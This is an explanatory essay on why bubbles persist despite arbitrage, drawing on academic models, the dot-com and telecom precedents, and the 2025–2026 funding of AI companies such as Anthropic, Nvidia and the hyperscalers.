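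Palm closed that day at $95.06, so 1.525 Palm shares cost $145, while a 3Com share closed at $81.81. At those prices, the rest of 3Com was worth minus $63 a share, or about minus $22 billion in all, even though it had about $10 a share in cash and securities. Investors could see the mistake without forecasting the market for hand-held computers, and newspapers pointed it out the next day.

Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler examined this case and several like it in a 2003 paper, *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* The obvious trade was to buy one 3Com share and sell 1.525 Palm shares short, but few Palm shares were available to borrow because only 5% of them traded, and many of those belonged to individuals who did not lend. Investors who could borrow shares paid as much as about 35% a year. They also risked a lender recalling the shares or 3Com dropping its plan. The implied value of the rest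 of 3Com stayed negative for about two months, and the gap narrowed as short sellers managed to borrow more Palm shares.

Palm is strong evidence that an obvious pricing error can last when few shares are available to borrow. The closest parallel today would be a newly listed company that has sold only a small fraction of its shares. Shares in the largest AI companies are cheap and easy to borrow, so other costs must explain why so few investors bet against them.

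### A wrong price can get worse

In 1990 Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann described a risk created by people who trade on mistaken beliefs, whom they called noise traders. Nobody can predict those beliefs, so a price that is wrong today may be even further from the asset's value tomorrow, even if nothing changes in the company's business.

Suppose a share worth $100 sells for $130. Each year there is a 60% chance that the enthusiasm ends and the price drops to $100, and a 40% chance that the gap doubles. A short seller who can wait forever is sure to make $30 in the end, before fees. One who must show results after a year has a 60% chance of gaining $30 and a 40% chance of losing $30, for an average gain of only $6. If she dislikes risk, she will bet little or nothing.

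In a second paper that year, the same four economists explained why informed investors might join in. Some people buy whatever has just gone up. Informed investors who know this can buy on good news, push the price above fundamental value and sell to the trend-followers in the next period.

### Clients who leave at the worst time

A trader can run out of money even on a trade that should be certain to make a profit. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, imagine two identical contracts for German government bonds, one priced at 240,000 marks in London and the other at 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and puts down deposits of 6,500 marks. If the Frankfurt price rises to 250,000, she has to pay 5,000 marks at once, although the two prices must meet in the end. If she cannot find the cash, she has to close the trade at a loss.

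Most people with the skill to find good bets against a bubble manage other people's money. When a bet loses money, their clients cannot tell whether the cause is bad luck, a price that has become even more wrong, or a poor manager, so it is reasonable for them to withdraw some of their money.

Shleifer and Vishny's numerical example uses an underpriced asset, but the reasoning also applies to an overpriced one. The asset is worth 1, and everyone will know this at the third date. At the first date, pessimistic investors would price it at 0.70 without managers' buying, but managers spend 0.20 on it and raise the price to 0.90. At the second date, the pessimism either lifts or deepens. If it deepens, the price without managers' buying would be only 0.60.

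In this example, each 1% that a manager loses reduces the money she manages by 1.2%, because clients withdraw some of what is left. If pessimism deepens, the price falls to 0.76 and the managers' funds fall from 0.20 to 0.16. Anyone who buys at that price and waits will earn 31%, up from 11% at the first date, yet the managers have to sell about 4% of their holding. If clients were more nervous and each 1% loss reduced the funds by 2%, the managers would have to sell a quarter of their holding at a price of 0.72.

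The prospect of withdrawals also leads managers to invest less from the start. They hold back some cash if they see more than a 35% chance that pessimism will deepen. At a 50% chance, they invest 0.17 instead of 0.20, and the price at the first date is lower.

A manager may be able to hold a losing trade because clients can take time to leave, some funds restrict withdrawals, and one with several kinds of trade will seldom lose on all of them at once. Shleifer and Vishny accept this for moderate price moves, but they point out that lenders usually ask for their money back before clients do. A manager may also close a losing trade early because she fears withdrawals. Rich outsiders could step in, but few know the market well enough. Shleifer and Vishny therefore expect arbitrage to be weakest when prices are furthest from fundamental value, and funds with a long record to hold out better than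 new ones.

### Being compared with the index

A manager who avoids overpriced shares instead of shorting them faces no margin calls or recalls. But her clients usually compare her with an index that includes those shares. Suppose she holds none of a group of shares that make up 30% of the index. If the group rises 40% and all other shares rise 10%, the index gains 19% and she gains 10%. If the group were only 5% of the index, she would trail by 1.5 percentage points.

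As AI companies have grown, avoiding them has become a larger bet. AI-related shares produced 75% of the S&P 500's returns between November 2022 and September 2025, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management figures in CP24's *Investor Michael Burry of ‘Big Short’ fame deregisters Scion Asset Management* (2025). If those shares were a third of the index at the start, the other two-thirds produced a quarter of the gain. A fund that held just the others would have made about three-eighths as much as the index over nearly three years, even if its manager was right that AI shares were overpriced.

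Managers also protect their reputations by acting alike. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein explained why in 1990, with a model that a small example can illustrate. Suppose that half of all managers are skilled and nobody knows which. Skilled managers all receive the same hint about whether shares will rise, and the hint is right three times in four. Unskilled managers might as well toss a coin. Clients watch two managers who each seem to follow their own judgement, and work out how likely it is that one of them, Ines, is skilled:

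| Outcome | Chance that Ines is skilled |
|---|---|
| Both right | 64% |
| Ines right, the other wrong | 50% |
| Both wrong | 50% |
| Ines wrong, the other right | 17% |

Ines's reputation does not suffer if she and the other manager are both wrong, because two skilled managers would have made the same mistake. Suppose the other manager has bought AI shares, but Ines thinks she should avoid them, and each manager is equally likely to be right. If she follows her own view, clients will on average put the chance that she is skilled at 33%. If she copies the other manager and clients do not realise it, their average estimate is 57%. Clients who do realise it learn nothing from her choice and stay at 50%, which is still better for her than 33%. Keynes made the same point in 1936: "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

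The result depends on skilled managers making the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, being wrong alongside others would not excuse a manager, and Ines would gain nothing by copying other managers.

### A penalty for being out of the market

A reputational cost of this kind changes the sell-out rule, which tells an arbitrageur to hold while the hazard rate h is below (g − r) ÷ β. Let k be the yearly cost of being out of the market, as a fraction of the share price. Someone who waits now earns the extra growth, g − r, and also avoids the penalty, so she should hold while

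h < (g − r + k) ÷ β.

Abreu and Brunnermeier mention the penalty for leaving in a footnote, but they print a minus sign in front of k, which would mean that the penalty makes investors leave sooner. The error comes from adding the penalty to the seller's payoff. Subtracting it changes the sign to a plus.

If the bubble is half of the price and the price beats cash by 20 points a year, a penalty of five cents a year on each dollar raises the hazard rate at which an arbitrageur sells from 40% a year to 50%. Because every arbitrageur waits longer, the bubble also lasts longer. In the earlier example where it takes six years for everyone to notice the overpricing:

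| Yearly penalty, k | Each arbitrageur waits | Bubble bursts after | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 years | 4.1 years | 56% |
| 1% | 1.4 years | 4.4 years | 59% |
| 2% | 1.7 years | 4.7 years | 61% |
| 5% | 3.0 years | 6.0 years | 70% |

Nobody has measured k for AI shares, but even a small k can matter. If a manager bears a tenth of her clients' gains and losses but all of the damage to her career, a 0.5% penalty influences her as much as a 5% penalty would if she were investing her own money.

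### Tiger and Quantum

Two of the best-known hedge funds of the 1990s made opposite decisions about internet shares. Julian Robertson of Tiger Management refused to buy them. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) found in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* that Tiger sold almost all its technology shares during 1999, and that the returns of Jaguar, its offshore fund, looked like those of a fund with a small bet against the sector.

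Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran the Quantum Fund for George Soros, also thought internet shares were overpriced. In early 1999 he bet that they would fall, but he was months too early, and he then switched to betting on a rise. In the third quarter of 1999, Soros's firm raised the share of its stock portfolio in highly priced Nasdaq companies from under 20% to about 60%.

Clients put money into Quantum as the boom went on and withdrew it from Tiger. In October 1999 Tiger doubled the notice that clients had to give before withdrawing, from three months to six, but its Jaguar fund still lost about a quarter of its assets to withdrawals in the last three months of the year. Robertson announced on 30 March 2000, less than three weeks after the Nasdaq peaked, that he was closing Tiger. (Abreu and Brunnermeier give the year as 1999.) He had been right about the shares, but the closure left him without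 a fund to profit from their fall.

Quantum was still heavily invested in technology shares when they fell, and Druckenmiller resigned in April 2000. He explained, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." Soros's firm survived, though, so a manager who had watched both cases would have concluded that riding the bubble was safer than staying out of it.

These are only two cases, and some of Tiger's clients would probably have left anyway, because it lost heavily on the Japanese yen in 1998 and held a large stake in an airline whose shares did badly. Still, the order of events closely matches Shleifer and Vishny's model.

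### Betting against AI shares in 2025 and 2026

The best-known bets against AI shares were made by Michael Burry, whose bet against American mortgages before 2008 featured in the book and film *The Big Short*. His firm, Scion Asset Management, managed $155 million in March 2025. That autumn it reported in a filing that it held put options on Nvidia and Palantir, a data-analysis company. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Here's How Michael Burry's Shorts Are Doing So Far in 2026* (2026) gives the Nvidia position as 13.5% of the portfolio, though such filings count options at the value of the shares they cover, which is far more than the options cost.

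Scion's registration with the US securities regulator ended on 10 November 2025. The Deep Dive, a Canadian news site, quoted an unverified letter in which Burry told investors that his view of what securities were worth had long differed from the market's. He gave Bloomberg a different explanation. According to Hedgeweek's *Burry still active in markets after Scion de-registration*, he said that Scion had been a vehicle for friends and family and that he would keep trading his own money. There is no evidence that withdrawals forced him out, so his case differs from Tiger's. But an investor who trades only his own money no longer has clients who can withdraw theirs at the wrong time.

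By February 2026 Palantir's shares had fallen enough that 24/7 Wall St. called Burry's view of the company vindicated, but his bet against Nvidia was going badly. He told his newsletter's readers in *MEGA Trading Post/Short Thoughts Mash-Up June 2, 2026* (Burry, 2026) that a prudent short seller closes losing positions quickly, and that in a rising market this can mean "death by a thousand cuts". He wrote that most of his own money was usually in shares he expected to rise. He was short Palantir, which he thought was trading at about 16 times its value.

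The Korea Daily's *Michael Burry* (2026) recounts how quickly he changed his positions later that year. In October 2026 he moved most of his bets against single companies into puts on the Nasdaq 100 index and a semiconductor fund. On 12 November, after a rebound that he called a trap, he said he had doubled his Nasdaq puts. On 20 November, when Nvidia's shares plunged, he bought options that would gain if they recovered, and these doubled in value within days. By 25 November he had sold all the Nasdaq puts.

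Burry sold because of the cost of the bet. *「大賣空」貝瑞暫時翻多！清空那指空單、手握25%現金 曝輝達下次放空價位* (黃, 2026) reports that he found the falling market had made puts expensive even on steady companies with little connection to AI, while selling shares short offered a limited gain against an unlimited loss. He still expected Nvidia to fall in the long run, and planned to bet against it again when the mood improved and the price neared $200. Until then, he will put no new pressure on the price.

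Short sellers of Nvidia made $14.7 billion in the ten trading days to 9 November 2026, the largest two-week profit from shorting any American share in at least ten years (Hillerberg, 2026, *Nvidia short sellers beat GameStop*). Two weeks later they lost more than $12 billion in a single day, when the unexpected return of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sent the shares up (The Korea Daily, 2026, *Nvidia short sellers*). Anyone who held a short position through both periods kept less than a fifth of the gain, and anyone who opened one in between only lost money.

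### Short sellers who succeed

Short sellers sometimes win, which counts against the idea that nobody can correct a high price. Jim Chanos bet against the energy trader Enron months before it went bankrupt in 2001. In a 2008 study of short selling on the New York Stock Exchange, Ekkehart Boehmer, Charles Jones and Xiaoyan Zhang found that the most heavily shorted shares did worse than the least shorted by more than one percentage point over the next 20 trading days. As a group, short sellers seem good at spotting overpriced companies.

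Betting against one overpriced company is easier than betting against a whole sector. An investor who thinks one software company is too expensive can sell its shares short and buy shares in a similar company, so the effects of news about both largely cancel out. Brunnermeier and Nagel point out that the technology sector as a whole had no close substitute in 1999, and the same is true of AI shares now.

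Such bets also have little money behind them. In December 1998, only 12 of the 746 hedge funds in a database cited by Brunnermeier and Nagel specialised in short selling. By 2000 such funds held 0.3% of all hedge-fund assets. Even the largest hedge funds rarely had more than $20 billion, while the companies on the Nasdaq were worth over $5 trillion. AI companies are now worth far more than that. Hedge funds increased their bets against the largest American technology companies in October 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds increase short bets against Big Tech*, but chip shares were already falling by then.

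A short seller who bet against the big semiconductor fund earlier, in January 2026, with Gus's $50 of collateral for each $100, would have lost all of it by the summer, months before chip shares fell. Burry wrote in his newsletter that he had heavily leveraged a short position only once, against mortgages in the 2000s, because that bet came with "a fairly concrete timeline". Many of those loans had low introductory interest rates that ended on dates written into the contracts, so he could estimate when borrowers would start to default, whereas AI shares have no such date.

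## How money keeps reaching AI companies

Most models of bubbles assume that new money will arrive, but in the AI boom much of it can be traced. Savers and lenders supply money to investors, who fund AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The developers pay hyperscalers for computing power, and the hyperscalers pay Nvidia for chips. Buying Nvidia shares on the stock exchange doesn't fund this chain, because the money goes to the seller. The companies get cash only when they sell new shares, borrow, or sell something to customers. If one of those sources runs out, they order less, and shareholders don't get the growth they paid for.

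### Private funding rounds

In a private funding round, a company sells new shares to a few investors at a negotiated price, which is then used to value the whole company. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, so the price paid for about 8% of the company set the value of all of it.

| Date | Anthropic's valuation | Multiple of the previous one |
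|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | $4.1 billion | |
| Early 2024 | $18.4 billion | 4.5 |
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | 3.3 |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | 3.0 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | 2.1 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | 2.5 |
| November 2026 (stock-market listing) | about $1.5 trillion | 1.6 |

Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) gives the last two figures. The value of early investors' shares rose less than the valuations in the table, because each round creates new shares. The $380 billion valuation includes $30 billion of new investors' cash, so the older shares were worth $350 billion, or 1.9 times the September valuation.

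Rising valuations alone are not evidence of a bubble. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about fourteenfold between the start of 2025 and February 2026, while its valuation grew about sixfold between March 2025 and February 2026. Investors were paying less for each dollar of revenue in February 2026 than in March 2025.

Private companies' share prices reflect optimists' views, as in Miller's model, because almost nobody lends out the shares for short selling. A fund that thinks Anthropic is worth half its valuation can only decline to invest, and the company can still raise money if enough other investors accept the price.

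New investors also often get better terms than other shareholders. Suppose an investor pays $100 million for a tenth of a company, with the right to get that money back first if someone buys the company. The reported valuation is $1 billion. If a buyer later pays only $200 million, the investor gets $100 million, while someone who owns an ordinary tenth gets about $11 million. Because the investor's shares are worth more than ordinary ones, $1 billion overstates the value of the whole company. In a 2020 study of 135 American private companies with valuations above $1 billion, Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev estimated that reported valuations were on average 48% above fair value. The distortion is smaller when a company is worth many times what investors have put in, as Anthropic was by 2026.

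Early investors in AI developers eventually need someone to buy their shares, because fast-growing developers spend their cash and pay no dividends. A venture capital fund usually has about ten years to return money to its clients, so it has to sell to a new investor, another company or the public.

A private company's valuation can take longer to fall because it has no new price between funding rounds. Anthropic's valuation changed only once between February and November 2026, while chip shares moved every day. A company with plenty of cash can also wait for a bad market to pass before raising more, but one that is running out must accept the price investors offer. If that price is below the last one, every investor learns at once that the others have become more doubtful.

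Alphabet and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic and record profits when its valuation rises, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A company that owned 10% of Anthropic could have recorded a gain of roughly $50 billion between February and May 2026 without receiving any cash. Such gains lower the owner's price-earnings ratio and make its shares look cheaper, but a fall in Anthropic's valuation would reverse the gains.

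### Anthropic's listing

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced its shares at $83, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. It had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78, but demand was strong enough to sell 980 million (Krudy 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The $81 billion it raised beat the record set by SpaceX (Dina 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*).

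The public bought roughly 5% of Anthropic at $83 a share, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes". His refusal to buy did not lower the price, because Anthropic needed only $81 billion from investors who disagreed with him.

Palm also sold about 5% of its shares in 2000, and those shares were very hard to borrow. Anthropic's shares may be easier to borrow because large institutions own many of them and often lend their holdings. If Anthropic's insiders cannot sell at first, their later sales could shrink any bubble in the price, as in Hong and colleagues' model.

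A listing also brings in money from investors who cannot join private rounds. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy, and index funds must buy at any price once their index includes the company. But newly listed shares compete with other shares for that money. Anthropic's $81 billion was about thirty times the net $2.62 billion that technology funds worldwide took in during the week to 11 November, so many buyers must have used spare cash or sold something else.

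Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) reported a European Central Bank (ECB) warning that a wave of large listings could be a sign of exuberance late in a boom. Owners have good reason to sell shares when buyers are overpaying. They also have good reason to when they need more money than private investors can supply, so a large listing is weak evidence that prices are too high.

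### A chip maker that funds its customers

Nvidia also invests in companies that buy its chips. It spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*).

One of those companies is CoreWeave, a "neocloud" that buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power. Nvidia invested another $2 billion in CoreWeave in January 2026, according to the Korean news report *엔비디아, AI 투자 '옥석 가리기'…"실제 수요·자금력 따질 것"* (박, 2026). Nvidia also gave financial guarantees for data centres and agreed to buy some of CoreWeave's computing capacity. Under an agreement from September 2025, Nvidia must, until 2032, buy capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to anyone else.

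Suppose CoreWeave borrows $4 billion, adds the $2 billion Nvidia paid for its shares, and spends it all on Nvidia chips. Nvidia receives $6 billion, which it reports as revenue. Its operating profit was about 67% of sales in its latest quarter, so the order adds about $4 billion to profit. The $2 billion it paid for the shares is an investment, so it reduces profit only if the shares lose value. CoreWeave owes its lenders $4 billion and has to find customers for the computing capacity. If it finds too few, Nvidia buys some of the unused capacity, which helps CoreWeave repay its loans.

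Suppliers in many industries, such as car makers, lend to their customers. The arrangement works if the final users pay enough to cover the cost of the chips. Until they do, Nvidia's reported sales depend partly on its own spending. Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the ECB, wrote in the foreword to its November 2026 *Financial Stability Review* that "circular financing is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

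Most demand for Nvidia's products does not seem to depend on its own investments. The $58.1 billion it spent on shares in other companies over nine months equals a little more than a quarter of its sales in the six months to October, which were about $212 billion. Some of the investment went to companies that are not major customers. But each dollar Nvidia invests can help a customer borrow several more, as in the CoreWeave example, so the sales that depend on its help could be larger than its investments.

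Nvidia also guarantees some of its customers' obligations. 박 puts its largest possible loss on guarantees at $118 billion, up from $108.5 billion a quarter earlier. Osmonbekov reports that $105 billion of the total supports one data-centre project in Ohio. Nvidia earns that much operating profit in about a quarter and a half at its present rate, so it could afford to pay. But it would probably have to pay when chip sales were falling and its stakes in AI companies were losing value. The analyst James Kisner described Nvidia to Osmonbekov as "double exposed" for this reason.

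On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company would examine future investments, commitments and guarantees more strictly. 钛媒体's *英伟达临时CEO：未来投资AI供应链将更“审慎”和“严谨”*, a Chinese report on her remarks, says customers without a strong credit rating must first find users for the chips they buy. Nvidia's commitments to neoclouds had already dropped from $36 billion to $32 billion in a quarter. But its commitments for parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, so it was still preparing for more sales. Six days after Kress spoke, the board reinstated Jensen Huang, who had built up the investments, so the stricter policy may not last.

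Supplier finance can delay a fall by replacing money from lenders and investors who have become cautious. If the supplier also becomes cautious, its weakest customers lose their funding at the same time and stop ordering chips, which reduces the supplier's own sales.

### What the hyperscalers spend

The largest source of money for chips and data centres is the hyperscalers' capital spending, which is their spending on long-lasting buildings and equipment. Through 2024 the largest technology companies paid for most of it from operating cash flow, the cash their business brings in after running costs. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* puts the big hyperscalers' capital spending at about $380 billion in 2025 and forecasts roughly twice as much in 2026.

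In its November review, the ECB found that free cash flow had turned negative in 2026 for most American hyperscalers. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital spending, and it is the money left to pay shareholders or repay debt. The review also cited outside forecasts that the biggest American technology companies' capital spending would total about $5.5 trillion by 2030. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports both the finding and the forecast.

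S&P Global Market Intelligence, a financial data company, published a similar figure on 2 December. It expects Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to spend $5.8 trillion from 2026 to 2030, up from its August estimate of $5.3 trillion, according to *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 金融界. After the companies published their autumn results, analysts raised their forecasts for 2026 to 2028 by $189 billion for capital spending but only $102 billion for operating cash flow. Capital spending is now forecast to use all of the companies' operating cash flow over those three years.

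Profits can look healthy while free cash flow is negative, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. Take a company that starts with no equipment and writes off each purchase evenly over five years:

| Year | Spent on equipment | Cost charged against profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | $20 billion |
| 2 | $200 billion | $60 billion |
| 3 | $300 billion | $120 billion |
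| 4 | $300 billion | $180 billion |
| 5 | $300 billion | $240 billion |

In year 3, the company spends two and a half times what it charges against profit. S&P expects this ratio to reach 206% for S&P 500 companies, the highest since the 1980s. The charge in the table doubles between years 3 and 5 although spending stays flat. So a share that looks reasonably priced relative to this year's profits may look expensive later, unless revenue from the new equipment grows fast enough to cover the higher charge.

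Executives know that some of the money may be wasted. Sundar Pichai, who runs Alphabet, told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in moving too slowly.

That argument can justify spending on a project that will probably disappoint. Suppose a company would lose $60 billion if it built an extra $100 billion of data centres and demand was weak, but would lose $300 billion of business if it did not build them and demand was strong. It should build if it thinks the chance of strong demand is above one in six. This reasoning does not rely on finding a greater fool, since the company does not need to sell the data centres to anyone.

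The argument is weaker for the industry than for a single company. Much of the $300 billion is business that a company would lose to its rivals. If they all build to protect it, they cannot all win it, and together they may build more capacity than even strong demand can fill.

Competition of this kind can keep spending high long after investors begin to doubt it, because no company wants to be the first to cut. But growth in chip sales depends on spending continuing to rise. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that nine large cloud companies, four of them Chinese, will spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027. If they spent $957 billion again in 2027, Nvidia's sales would probably stop growing, even though spending would still be at a record level.

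### Borrowing that balance sheets leave out

Hyperscalers cover the gap between spending and cash partly by selling bonds. They issued more than $100 billion in bonds in 2025, over three times the average of the previous five years, according to *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk* (Eufinger and Sakasai, 2026).

Much larger obligations do not appear as debt. Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana belongs to a joint venture in which the investment firm Blue Owl Capital holds 80%. The venture sold bonds to pay for the construction, and Meta will rent the site. The first lease lasts only four years, but Meta has promised the venture a capped payment if it leaves within the first 16 years and the site has lost too much value. Bondholders earn 6.58% a year and rely mostly on Meta's promises, but the bonds are the venture's debt. American accounting rules do not require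 Meta to record the lease as a liability until the site is in use.

*Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, published by the Bank for International Settlements (an organisation of central banks), calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing". Lichtenberg reports that the ECB counted more than $4 trillion of commitments of this general kind at eight companies in mid-2026. The Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion at seven, including leases that have not started, contracts that a company must pay for even if it does not use the service, and guarantees of what a building will be worth. The companies have not borrowed this money, and if their sales grow as planned they will pay most of the bills out of revenue. But they cannot easily cancel the commitments if sales disappoint, and the ECB warned that the debt behind the buildout would then gradually appear on their own balance sheets.

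Structures like Hyperion can delay a fall, because they let a company keep building without reporting more debt. They can also spread a fall to lenders. A venture may have to replace its loans when private lenders are withdrawing, and the guarantees may come due when the hyperscaler is short of cash.

### What higher interest rates do

In September 2026 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time in more than three years, and NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) named this as one cause of investors' worries about AI. Higher rates matter most to builders who borrow most of the cost. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, its owners borrow $8 billion of that, and it earns $700 million a year after running costs and wear:

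| Interest rate on the loan | Yearly interest | Left for the owners | Return on their $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $400 million | $300 million | 15% |
| 6.5% | $520 million | $180 million | 9% |
| 8% | $640 million | $60 million | 3% |

A rise of three percentage points in interest rates removes four-fifths of the owners' return, so they would have little reason to start another project. Data centres with fixed-rate loans are not affected until the loans come due, so higher rates can take years to have their full effect.

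Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, wrote to two members of the European Parliament on 6 November that large bond sales had increased hyperscalers' borrowing costs in dollars and euros, but had only small and temporary effects on similar companies.

The largest hyperscalers can easily afford higher interest rates. The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI debt just hit $350bn* reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle added about $350 billion of debt in five years and paid $10 billion in interest last year. An extra two percentage points of interest on that debt would cost them $7 billion a year, while Google alone brought in roughly $64 billion of cash in one quarter. Oracle is in a weaker position because its debt is about 2.5 times its yearly sales. Neoclouds and data-centre ventures, which borrow against contracts, are also more exposed.

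### Telecom companies in the late 1990s

The closest precedent for this kind of finance is the building of American telecom networks in the late 1990s. After Congress opened local telephone markets to competition in 1996, new companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Industry executives said internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would multiply it nearly 2,000 times in three years. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman estimated that it was doubling about once a year, which would multiply it eightfold in three years. Engineers were also learning to send far more data through each fibre, which added to the surplus of capacity.

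In the late 1990s, telecom equipment makers lent their customers money to buy equipment. Lucent, the largest American one, agreed in 1998 to finance up to $2 billion of purchases by Winstar, a young company that sold wireless connections to office buildings. In April 2001 Lucent refused to lend another $90 million, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy within weeks. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the oceans, failed in January 2002 with more than $12 billion of debt.

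People eventually used the telecom networks, as Croucher notes, but demand came too late for many of the companies that built them. Croucher cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond on these companies' soaring investment and later bankruptcies. Investors can therefore be right about a technology and still be ruined if they borrowed expecting customers to come sooner.

AI data centres may be less useful than fibre to whoever buys them after a bankruptcy. Fibre lasts for decades, but companies usually write off AI chips over five or six years, and chips make up more than half the cost of a typical AI data centre. If demand came seven years late, the buildings and power connections would still be valuable, but most of the chips would be obsolete.

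A common defence of AI debt is that pension funds and insurers are better lenders than banks for a data centre that lasts 20 years, because they can wait that long for their money. Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, an investment firm that makes loans of this kind, argued this in a paper for an ECB conference (Slok, 2026). Such lenders are indeed less likely to demand their money back suddenly, but the chips will wear out long before a 20-year loan ends. Lichtenberg reports that the ECB listed loans that outlast what they paid for among the parallels with 2008.

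### How much profitable companies pay themselves

Most of the telecom start-ups had little money besides what they could raise, while the hyperscalers run some of the most profitable businesses in the world. EconoTimes' *Five Cloud Firms Face a Projected $93.4 Billion Cash Flow Gap* (2026) reported a forecast that the five companies' spending would exceed their operating cash by that amount in 2026. If they spend about $760 billion, double the 2025 figure, the gap is only about an eighth of their spending, and operating cash covers the rest. Analysts expect their combined net debt, which is borrowing minus cash, to be $285 billion in 2028. That is small compared with $5.8 trillion of spending, although it leaves out many of the commitments that the ECB and the Federal Reserve counted.

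Economists who have studied the wider financial risk mostly find it limited so far. In *Financing the AI boom* (January 2026), Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees judged the risks to the economy and the financial system to be moderate, provided that AI companies met high expectations for their earnings. The stress test described by Chicago Booth found that losses could reach $140 billion, mostly for investors outside the regulated banking system, and that a repeat of the 2008 crisis was unlikely. Croucher notes that hyperscalers' earnings had broadly kept pace with expectations.

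The hyperscalers can therefore keep paying for longer than the telecom companies could, even if shareholders and lenders become more cautious. But the case for their spending depends heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic, which both lose money. Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon have signed contracts for $2.5 trillion of services they have not yet delivered, 金融界 reports. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about $998 billion of that. Anthropic's record listing raised about a twelfth as much, so most of the rest has to come from the two companies' future customers or from new investment.

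## The dot-com boom: three years from warning to peak

The telecom companies of the late 1990s were part of a wider boom in internet and technology shares. That boom is the best-documented test of whether professionals knowingly ride bubbles. Well-known people publicly expressed doubts years before prices peaked. Large investors had to report their shareholdings to the American regulator every quarter, and researchers later used Nasdaq trading records to work out who had bought and who had sold.

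Most accounts measure the boom by the Nasdaq composite, an index of the shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange. Fox Business' *Milestones for the Nasdaq composite index* gives the main dates. The index first closed above 1,000 in July 1995 and above 3,000 in November 1999, and passed 5,000 four months later. It peaked at 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000 and fell 78% to a low of 1,114.11 on 9 October 2002. Over the same period the S&P 500 lost 44%, according to the Associated Press (2013).

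### The warnings and the Nasdaq's level at each

On 3 December 1996 the governors of the Federal Reserve held a private meeting about share prices. Abby Joseph Cohen of Goldman Sachs argued that changes in the economy justified the prices. The economists John Campbell and Robert Shiller argued that the market would at best stay flat and might crash, as DeLong and Magin (2006) recount from a newspaper report in *A Short Note on the Size of the Dot-Com Bubble*. Campbell and Shiller (2001) later set out their reasoning in *Valuation Ratios and the Long-Run Stock Market Outlook*. Since 1872, whenever prices had climbed far above dividends, the ratio had eventually returned to normal, mostly because prices fell rather than because dividends rose. Shiller had already written in mid-1996 that "long run investors should stay out of the market for the next decade", though he warned readers to treat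 the forecast with great caution.

Two days after the meeting, the Federal Reserve's chairman gave an after-dinner speech in Washington, *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society*, in which he asked how anyone could know "when irrational exuberance has unduly escalated asset values" (Greenspan, 1996). The question took up a few words of an 18-page speech (Los Angeles Times, 1996). Share prices fell by 3% in Tokyo and Hong Kong and by 4% in London and Frankfurt, and American shares opened 2% lower. The American market made up the loss within weeks.

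Other doubts followed. *The Economist* put "America's bubble economy" on its cover in April 1998. In the spring of 1999, the managers of George Soros's Quantum Fund bet that internet shares would fall. That September, Steve Ballmer of Microsoft called technology valuations absurd. On 13 January 2000, according to a San Francisco Fed letter, Greenspan raised the possibility that investors had overreacted to recent innovations.

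| Warning | Nasdaq at the time | Months to the peak | Further rise to the peak | Change from warning to October 2002 low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenspan, December 1996 | about 1,300 | 39 | 288% | −14% |
| *The Economist*, April 1998 | about 1,870 | 23 | 170% | −40% |
| Quantum's bet, spring 1999 | about 2,500 | 11 | 102% | −55% |
| Ballmer, September 1999 | about 2,750 | 6 | 84% | −59% |
| Greenspan, January 2000 | about 3,960 | 2 | 27% | −72% |

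By October 2002 the index was lower than it had been at the time of any of these warnings. Adjusted for inflation, it had already returned to its December 1996 level by September 2001, according to the R Street Institute's *Alan Greenspan’s ‘irrational exuberance,’ then and now*.

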